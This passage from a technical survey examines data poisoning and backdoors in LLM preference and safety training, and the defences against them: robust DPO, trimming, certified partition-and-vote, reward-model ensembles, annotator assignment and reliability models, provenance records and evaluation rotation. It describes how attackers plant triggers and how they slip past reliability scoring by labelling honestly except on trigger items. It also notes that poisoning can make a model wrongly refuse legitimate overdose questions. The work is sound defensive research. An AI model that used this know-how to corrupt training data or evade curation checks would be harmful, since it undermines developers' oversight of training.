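for *q* between *e* and 1 − *e*. If *q* is 20% and the developer sets *e* to 5%, the honest answer's lead grows from 1.4 to 1.6. But if the attacker has reversed 60% of the labels on the topic, the harmful answer's lead grows from 0.41 to 0.45. The correction strengthens whichever side has the majority.

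In a backdoor attack, the attacker supplies all the labels for examples containing the secret trigger. Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO's corrected loss pushes the model towards each recorded label harder than ordinary DPO does, by a constant *e*/(1 − 2*e*). Ordinary DPO's push fades as the model learns the label, while the corrected push never falls below that constant. A model trained with robust DPO should therefore learn a backdoor slightly more readily than one trained with ordinary DPO. Robust DPO is a good remedy for careless annotators' mistakes, but it does not protect against backdoors.

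### Tests against deliberate reversal

Yang and colleagues designed a defence against attackers who choose which labels to reverse. In a simplified model whose scores are linear in an answer's features, reversing a label changes the training gradient by an amount that depends only on the difference between the features of the two answers being compared. A developer can therefore calculate this amount before training, without knowing which labels are false, and drop the *K* pairs whose reversal would do the most damage.

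They tested this on 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit, with 48,000 labels (30%) reversed. They measured how far each trained model's choices among 100 candidate answers diverged from those of a model trained on clean labels, with zero meaning no difference. When the attacker reversed the highest-impact pairs, the divergence was 0.155 with ordinary DPO and 0.018 with trimming. This test favoured trimming, since the attacker had reversed exactly the pairs that trimming removes. For random reversals, trimming made almost no difference (0.039 against 0.041).

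A third attack used reversals selected to steer the model towards a particular target. Trimming alone left the model's parameters slightly further from the clean model's than ordinary DPO did. Most methods did better with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and adding trimming to that penalty reduced the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118.

The models in the main experiments were linear functions of 384 features, far simpler than a chat model. Yang and colleagues call the 30% rate a severe stress test, and found that when fewer labels were reversed, the defence could do more harm than the attack. Most attacks described earlier used 5% or less. Trimming may also work poorly on safety data, because it removes the pairs with the most different answers, which probably include many that contrast a clear refusal with a harmful answer.

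*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes another family of methods, which don't model label errors but train for the worst case among datasets resembling the real one. One of them, which Yang and colleagues used as a baseline, gives extra weight to records with above-average loss, and those records could easily include ones with reversed labels.

### Guarantees when a minority of records can be anything

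Corruption-robust RLHF drops the assumption of random errors. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, imagine an attacker who reads the whole dataset and changes up to a fraction *ε* of the records in any way, including the answers. Their method learns the reward function and chooses which records to trust at the same time:

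$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \max_{|S| = (1-\varepsilon)N}\; \sum_{n\in S} \ln P_\theta(o_n \mid x_n)$$

Here *θ* is the reward function's parameters, *N* is the number of records, and *S* is the set of records the method keeps. For record *n*, *oₙ* is the label and *xₙ* is the difference between the two answers' features. The algorithm fits *θ*, keeps the records that *θ* fits best, and repeats until the fit stops improving.

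Mandal and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the resulting model's average reward can fall below that of the best possible model. The limit depends on coverage, which is how much the comparisons vary along each feature. If they vary enough along every feature, by a measure that must be at least 5*ε*, the limit is roughly proportional to *ε*. Under weaker conditions, which require the data to cover only the features that matter for good behaviour, the limit grows with the square root or the fourth root of *ε*, so reducing the poison a hundredfold lowers the limit only about tenfold or threefold.

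Coverage also affects how many pairs an attacker must add. Nika and colleagues found that this number depends partly on how the features vary in the clean data.

No honest record contains a secret trigger, so a trigger violates the strongest coverage condition. The weaker conditions may still hold, but the guarantee is about average reward, which a backdoor barely changes if hardly anyone types its trigger phrase. The theory is therefore more relevant to attacks that change a model's behaviour broadly, such as making all its answers longer.

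This work is also far from practical use. The proofs assume linear rewards, and the limits grow so quickly with the number of features that they would probably be too loose to help with a language model. Mandal and colleagues tested their method only in a simulated grid world. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the same kind of analysis to several agents.

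### Partition and vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a guarantee that does cover triggers. The developer splits the training data into *k* parts, using a fixed rule that assigns each record based only on its own contents. The developer then trains a separate model on each part and outputs the answer that gets the most votes.

Each added record goes into one part, so it can change at most one model's vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. If the leader has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the result is certain to survive

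$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added or removed records, where *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Editing a record counts as two changes, because the edited version may belong in a different part.

Suppose a developer splits 12,000 safety examples among 101 models, about 119 each. For a certain harmful request, 80 models vote to refuse and 21 vote to comply. Adding 29 examples can flip at most 29 votes, whatever the examples contain, so refusal would still win 51 to 50. Adding 30 could change the outcome by making the vote 50 to 51.

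The guarantee rests on the very pessimistic assumption that one bad example can reverse a model's vote. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to backdoors in Llama, and it implies that a model trained on 119 examples would need about 24 poisoned ones to respond to the trigger 75% of the time. Reversing 30 votes might therefore take around 700 poisoned examples, although the formula was fitted to larger training sets.

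*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee covers backdoors because a trigger in the prompt has no effect unless the attacker has also poisoned some training data. The guarantee holds only if the models agree by a wide margin when the trigger is present.

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photos (CIFAR-10). The fourth column is the number of changes that could be made to the training data with at least half of the test images still classified correctly.

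| Data | What the attacker can change | Models | Changes withstood | Accuracy without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Whole records | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST | Whole records | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Whole records | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Whole records | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 50 | 25 | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% |

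Training more models allows a larger margin, but each model learns from less data. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 made them so much less accurate that the guarantee shrank. The method did much better when the attacker could change only labels, because every model could then learn general features from all the pictures. Preference data is similar when annotators only choose between answers and someone the developer trusts supplies the rest of the data.

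*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees by using each record to train several models. Further gains may be small. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs *n* clean examples to get a prediction right, a dataset of *N* examples can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If so, partition and vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided it uses the most data-efficient learner.

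A developer could also partition the data by contributor. All of one annotator's data would then affect only one vote, and the 29 in the example would be dishonest annotators instead of poisoned records. This works only if nobody can open several accounts.

### Voting on generated text

Splitting a fine-tuning dataset doesn't add much training, since each example still trains one model, but all 101 models have to run for every token they generate. The combined answers are also worse on rare subjects, because if the dataset has 50 examples on some topic, at least 51 of the 101 models are trained on none of them. Splitting a pretraining corpus a hundred ways would produce a hundred weak models, so the models that vote would normally be fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and poison in that model could affect every vote.

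Guarantees are also harder to give for generated text, because each token depends on the ones before it, so a guarantee for the tenth token no longer applies if the attacker can change the second. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, also argue that many changes are harmless, so they distinguish stability, where no token changes, from validity, where the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output.

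Suppose 80 models vote on the first word of a reply to a harmful request, and "I" gets 40 votes, "Sorry" gets 38 and "Sure" gets 2. Two poisoned examples could be enough to change the first word from "I" to "Sorry", but this hardly matters because both words begin refusals. To make "Sure" win, the attacker has to move at least 25 votes to it from the other two words. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates this second number.

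In preference training, Ghitu and Wicker could certify stability for eight tokens, enough to cover the opening of a refusal but not the rest. They also certified the validity of an agent's tool calls against an attacker who modifies up to 0.5% of the dataset. The guarantees were much stronger for SFT than for DPO. In tests against actual backdoor attacks, splitting and voting reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Fine-tuning only part of each model made the ensemble faster but weakened the guarantees, and Ghitu and Wicker consider the time needed to generate an answer an open problem.

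### Ensembles of reward models

If only the reward models vote, the developer doesn't have to run many models for every user. The reward models score answers during training, and users get a single chat model.

A poisoned reward model's influence depends on how the developer combines the scores. Suppose five reward models score a harmful answer at −2, −2, −1.5, −1 and +20, and the last is poisoned. The average is 2.7, so training would reward the answer. The median is −1.5, and a median stays within the range of the clean models' scores as long as most of the models are clean. Taking the lowest score is even stricter, since one clean model can block a harmful answer. But an attacker who wants the chat model to refuse too much could then use one poisoned model to block helpful answers on a topic.

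The reward models also need separate training data. If they differ only in their random seeds, they all learn from the same false labels. Even splitting the data at random may not help much, because each part then has about the same share of poisoned labels as the whole. Splitting by contributor avoids this by keeping each person's labels together.

An ensemble like this could block poisoned preference labels in RLHF. It could probably also block the SFT backdoors of Sanderson and colleagues, which failed under PPO when the reward model was clean. It does not protect DPO, which has no separate reward model.

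### Rewards that a program can check

When a program assigns the reward, a dishonest annotator has no label to reverse. The program can, for example, run code against tests or compare a mathematical answer with the known solution.

The attacker can still corrupt whatever the program relies on. A wrong reference answer rewards wrong solutions, and a missing test lets insecure code pass. Safety rules often depend on a label attached to the prompt, as NVIDIA's ranking rule for Nemotron 3 Nano does. If a dataset publisher marked legitimate questions about overdoses as harmful, such a rule could reward the model for refusing to answer them.

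A check also does little to change behaviour it doesn't measure. Rewarding Zhan and colleagues' agents for fixing bugs left the credential-leaking backdoor almost intact. A test for leaked credentials would help only if some training tasks contained the trigger, because otherwise the agent would never leak anything for the test to penalise.

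## Collection and curation practices that limit any one contributor

Training methods have to work with whatever share of the data an attacker has supplied. Developers can reduce that share earlier, when they decide who writes each prompt, who labels it and how soon it enters training. Researchers have tested some of these practices in experiments, while others rest on arithmetic or expert advice.

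### Taking the label away from the prompt's author

Rando and Tramèr gave their attacker control of both the prompt and its label, and assumed that nobody checks the labels for sabotage. Suppose an attacker supplies 5% of the prompts and 5% of the labels in a dataset of 42,500 preference pairs, about the size of the one Rando and Tramèr used. If the attacker labels their own prompts, they corrupt 2,125 pairs.

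Now suppose the developer sends each prompt to one randomly chosen rater other than its author. The attacker can reach their own prompts only through accomplices or extra accounts. If those accounts supply 5% of all ratings, they label about 106 of the 2,125 prompts. With three random raters and a majority vote, the attacker needs at least two of the three, and the chance of that is

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

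or about 15 prompts. An attacker with a single account can't corrupt any, because one vote never makes a majority.

| Who labels the attacker's 2,125 prompts | Pairs corrupted |
| --- | --- |
| The attacker | 2,125 |
| One random rater | 106 |
| Majority of three random raters | 15 |
| Majority of five random raters | 2 or 3 |
| Majority of three raters who choose their own tasks | up to 2,125 |

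The first change provides most of the benefit and doesn't require the developer to buy extra labels. It also weakens a secret trigger, because with one random rater, prompts that contain the trigger now have about 2,019 honest labels. By the formula in the section on preference labels, the refusal leads by ln(2,019/106), or 2.9 points, on those prompts. With three raters, it leads by 4.9 points.

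Real raters disagree, so these figures are too optimistic. If honest raters choose the harmful answer 20% of the time, a majority of three chooses it on 10.4% of prompts without an attacker and on 14.5% with an attacker who supplies 5% of the ratings. The refusal still leads by 1.8 points. Rando and Tramèr suggested separating the two jobs but did not test it, so the case for it rests on calculations like this one.

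The last row of the table shows what happens if the developer gives up random assignment. Three ratings for each of 42,500 prompts make 127,500 ratings. An attacker who supplies 5% of them, or 6,375, has exactly enough to give all three ratings on every prompt the attacker wrote. Two ratings per prompt would be enough, so 3.3% of the ratings could corrupt as many pairs as the attacker did by labelling alone. Many crowdsourcing sites let workers pick their tasks, so this is a practical concern.

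Small pools have a similar weakness. If a developer draws three raters for each medical prompt from a pool of ten specialists, two colluding specialists will both rate 6.7% of the prompts. Majority voting also gives less protection as the colluding group grows. A group that supplies 20% of the ratings controls 10.4% of the outcomes, and one that supplies half the ratings controls half the outcomes.

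*The Importance of Worker Reputation Information in Microtask-Based Crowd Work Systems* (2016) describes a standard scheme from crowdsourcing theory that assigns tasks at random, with the same maximum number of tasks for every selected worker. The scheme was meant to produce accurate results from workers of unknown quality, but it also limits an attacker.

### Caps, identity checks and known answers

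Without a cap on individual contributions, one person can easily supply 5% of a dataset. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) lists the contributions to several public datasets. In one of them, 677 workers gave 12,863 labels, an average of 19 each, but the busiest worker gave 967, or 7.5% of the total. In another, one of 164 workers labelled all 800 items and so supplied 10% of the labels.

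A cap of 1% of the data per account would force an attacker who wants to contribute 5% to use five accounts. The cap's value depends on identity checks, because people share accounts and work under several names. The support for caps is theoretical, and the support for identity checks is mostly expert advice. Like the logins that Arena added, both measures make an attack harder but don't rule it out.

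Known-answer checks mix in items whose correct label the developer already knows. They are good at catching careless workers, since someone who clicks at random between two answers has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten of them. But a saboteur who mislabels only items that contain a trigger will pass every check without one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for annotators whose standards drift unintentionally over time.

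An audit that relabels a sample of each person's work is harder to evade, because the sample may include the bad records. Suppose two honest raters disagree on 25% of pairs, and the developer has somebody relabel 40 of each contributor's pairs. An honest contributor would have about 10 disagreements, and one who reversed every label would have about 30. A contributor who reversed only a tenth of their labels would have about 12, which could easily be chance. An attacker could avoid detection this way, but they would have to label half the dataset to corrupt 2,125 pairs, because nine of every ten labels would be honest.

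### Waiting before using new data

NIST lists three early cases of real-world poisoning. In 2016 Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and took it down within 24 hours, after users taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted variants of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, until it misclassified that family. All three attacks relied on the system updating itself continuously from new data.

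A delay between collection and training would have removed that advantage. The incidents are evidence that the danger is real, but they didn't test whether a delay works. A delay only helps if somebody examines the data in the meantime, for example by comparing a new annotator's choices with those of established ones. It does little against a patient attacker who behaves well until the probation ends.

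### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote counts every rater equally. The Dawid-Skene model, which developers of crowdsourcing systems have used widely, estimates each rater's reliability and the correct labels together. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, set out the version for two labels. Applied to safety data, *α_k* is the probability that rater *k* calls a harmful answer harmful, and *β_k* is the probability that they call a harmless one harmless. If *p* is the share of answers that are harmful, and *x_k* is 1 when rater *k* says "harmful" and 0 otherwise, the odds that a given answer is harmful are

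$$\frac{\omega}{1-\omega} = \frac{p}{1-p}\prod_k \left(\frac{\alpha_k}{1-\beta_k}\right)^{x_k}\left(\frac{1-\alpha_k}{\beta_k}\right)^{1-x_k}$$

where *ω* is the probability that it is harmful. The software starts with a guess at the labels and calculates each rater's *α* and *β* from how often they agree with it. It then uses those values to improve the labels, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

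If a rater is right 95% of the time on both kinds of answer, their vote multiplies the odds of the answer they chose by 19. A 60% rater's vote multiplies them by only 1.5, so one 95% rater outweighs seven 60% raters who disagree. A rater who is right half the time has no effect. A vote from a rater who is right only 10% of the time is evidence for the opposite answer, so even a saboteur who always lies helps identify the correct one.

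Experiments support this for crude sabotage. In *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues added malicious workers to two real datasets and compared eight ways of combining the answers. When the malicious workers always lied, Dawid-Skene was among the most robust methods and failed only when nearly half the workers were malicious. In a simulation from *Confident in the Crowd* (2021), similar probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until about 35% of workers were adversaries. A simpler weighted vote did worse than a plain majority vote once adversaries reached about 30%.

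The result reversed when the malicious workers lied only about chosen items. Dawid-Skene became one of the most vulnerable methods in Tahmasebian and colleagues' tests, because the attackers' correct answers on other items earned them high reliability scores. Accuracy over the whole dataset rose as more attackers joined, since most of their answers were correct. Miao and colleagues found that building up a good score this way was far more damaging than constant lying, although their main tests assumed that the attacker could see everyone else's labels.

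A contributor who plants a backdoor labels honestly except when the trigger appears, so a high reliability score is no reason to skip the audit. In Tahmasebian and colleagues' tests, the methods that held up best when attackers chose which items to mislabel were a neural network and a form of majority voting that penalises workers for their answers on disputed items. More answers per item also helped, as the dataset with 20 per item was harder to corrupt than the one with three.

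Reliability models can also conflict with caps. *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing* (2018) simulated 100 workers and 1,000 two-choice tasks. When each worker gave 100 labels, Dawid-Skene stayed accurate even when almost half the workers were hostile. When each worker gave only 2 or 10 labels, it did little better than chance, because there were too few answers to estimate each worker's reliability well. Grouping similar workers and estimating reliability for the group worked much better. A developer with a large dataset can avoid the problem by setting the cap as a share of the total, because 1% of 42,500 labels is still 425.

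Numerical ratings are riskier than choices between two answers because one person can give an extreme score. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) attacked a method that weights workers by estimated reliability, using sentiment ratings from −100 to 100. When 10% of the workers were malicious, the average error rose to 93.69. Taking the median of the ratings is safer than averaging them, as with ensembles of reward models.

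Newer methods use reliability estimates in training. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability from conflicting judgements and gives more reliable preferences more weight when training the language model. This method addresses inconsistency, and it would presumably also give more weight to the preferences of an attacker with a high reliability score.

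Theorists have considered harder cases. Kleindessner and Awasthi, in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, allow almost half of the workers to collude perfectly and choose which tasks they get wrong. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) defines reliable workers as those whose judgements match the developer's on average, and allows them to be a minority. The developer then has to label some items itself, because votes alone can't show which of two consistent groups is honest.

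### Honest minorities

Dawid-Skene assumes every item has one correct label. This is reasonable for a question such as whether two product listings describe the same tablet, but much less reasonable for a contested question about safety. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that some comparisons may have no single correct answer, because different users want different things.

Suppose a fifth of the raters have worked in drug treatment and consider advice on preventing overdoses safe, while most others consider it harmful. The model would rate the first group as unreliable and might also discount their votes on unrelated subjects. An AI trained on the resulting dataset would learn to refuse legitimate questions about overdoses, the same harm that Wu and colleagues caused on purpose with their poisoned benchmark.

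*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives a related theoretical example. If some workers are experts on only one type of item, Dawid-Skene can give them most of the weight and mislabel the other type, which a simple majority vote would have labeled correctly.

Removing annotators can change a dataset a lot. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dropped the annotators with highly inconsistent responses, which reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many such responses are not real preferences, so the filtered verdicts may well be better. But choosing a filter that changes this many verdicts is also a decision about what the model should refuse, and somebody should review it as such.

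Inconsistency is at least a better reason than disagreement to drop a contributor. A developer can also ask narrower questions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how DeepMind asked annotators in 2022 whether an answer broke a specific rule, such as one against offering financial advice. People can still disagree about that, but less of the disagreement will come from their values, so an unusual label is stronger evidence of a mistake or sabotage. Keeping every individual label, rather than only the winning one, lets the developer later revisit how it settled any remaining disagreement.

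### Records that let a developer undo the damage

Provenance records can show who made a bad contribution and what it affected, though they don't stop it. The most detailed official advice is in *AI Data Security*, which the US NSA issued in May 2025 with two other US agencies and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI, though much of it applies to developers.

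The guidance recommends digital signatures and cryptographic hashes, which some web datasets already use to expose altered files. The original dataset should carry a signature, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision. The guidance explicitly includes data for alignment and RLHF. A ledger that allows additions but no deletions records each change. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should abort the run and investigate.

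Carlini and colleagues' work on web pictures gives hash checks some experimental support, though resizing caused many false alarms. That problem shouldn't arise with purchased preference records, which shouldn't change after delivery, so a mismatch deserves attention. But a matching hash shows only that the data hasn't changed. If a dishonest annotator signs a reversed label, both the signature and the hash will be valid.

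Labelling each training example with its contributor's identifier helps most after somebody discovers a problem. NIST describes "poison forensics", which traces a model's misbehaviour back to the training examples that caused it. The developer can then use the identifiers to remove everything that those contributors supplied, including records that no filter flagged. NIST also discusses exact unlearning as a way to protect privacy. The developer deletes the data and retrains the model from scratch, or from a checkpoint saved before the data entered training.

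Retraining without a contributor's safety data takes fairly little compute if the developer has a checkpoint from before that data was used. If the bad records entered at the DPO stage, the developer can restart from the SFT checkpoint. Olmo 3's post-training used less than 1% as many tokens as its pretraining, although reinforcement learning uses more computation per token. A fixed snapshot of the dataset lets the developer repeat the run with only one contributor's records removed.

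Copies of a poisoned example are harder to remove. If a developer translates its safety examples, as NVIDIA did, deleting a poisoned original leaves its translations in place unless each one records its source. The same applies to rewritten prompts and to answers that a model selected using a corrupted reward model's scores. The NSA's guidance recommends saving each permanent edit as a new entry and documenting the changes, which would make these copies traceable. This is sound expert advice, but the guidance includes no measurement of how completely developers can follow it.

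### Private tests, rotation and replication

*AI Data Security* says little about evaluation data beyond advising that training, development and evaluation sets not overlap. The case for stronger measures comes mainly from the attacks described earlier and simple probability.

Keeping test items private prevents a developer from training on them by accident and stops outsiders from tuning a model to them, but the items can reveal a backdoor only if they cover the poisoned topic. Suppose a model wrongly refuses everything on a topic that accounts for 1% of harmless requests. A random test of 250 harmless requests has a 92% chance of including the topic, but it would contain only two or three examples on average. The refusal rate would rise by about one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for noise.

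Rotating the items makes the pattern easier to see. If the developer replaces them each quarter and pools a year's results by topic, about 10 failures on the same subject will appear among 1,000 requests. Retired items are still useful, because a model that does much better on them than on new items of similar difficulty has probably trained on them.

Independent replication limits what a dishonest tester can hide. Suppose two teams look for ways to make a model comply with harmful requests, and each independently finds 60% of the model's weaknesses. Together they would find 84%. If a member of one team hides everything that team found, the developer still learns of the other team's 60%, whereas it would learn of none if it had hired only the first team. For this to work, the teams should write their own questions and use graders trained on different data.

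Roles should be separated for tests as well. Whoever writes a question should not be the only person who decides its reference answer. Capping each author's share of the questions also limits how much one person can change the score.

### Official guidance and developers' practice

NIST's 2025 report names RLHF as a possible target because developers may deliberately collect data from many people. To counter poisoning in generative AI, it mainly recommends verifying downloads and filtering data, but it warns that poison in a large corpus may be very hard to find. It also suggests designing applications to treat the model as untrusted, so that a successful attack does less damage.

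Two recommendations in the NSA's guidance fit the experimental evidence poorly. One is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data and the model "forgets" the poison. This can help against general damage, but Souly and colleagues found that 100 times as much clean data hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor. The other is to treat abrupt, dramatic changes in performance as a sign of an attack and gradual ones as ordinary drift, but a backdoored model shows neither until somebody uses the trigger.

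The EU AI Act's article on robustness, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, but it doesn't prescribe a method. High-risk uses include hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, so a general chatbot isn't automatically covered. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk separately, under Article 55.

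An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 also postponed the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Developers have checked annotators in different ways. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* quotes Anthropic's 2022 paper on its preference data, which says that the company did not filter workers by how often they agreed with others, unlike OpenAI in a paper from the same year. Anthropic banned a small number of workers whose work was very poor and otherwise hoped that diverse data would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked set. That choice protects honest annotators with minority views, but combined with one annotator per prompt, it does little to stop a saboteur. The two 2022 papers may not describe what either company does now.

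The newer disclosures from NVIDIA and Anthropic give more detail about published datasets, which outsiders can inspect, than about the people and vendors who supply labels. To judge how much power one contributor has, an outsider would also need to know the largest share of the labels that any person or vendor supplied, how many independent labels each item received, and what proportion of labels were rechecked.

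Contracts can't substitute for those figures. The NSA advises buyers to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of data known to be compromised, but a vendor with an undetected saboteur on its staff could sign that certificate in good faith.
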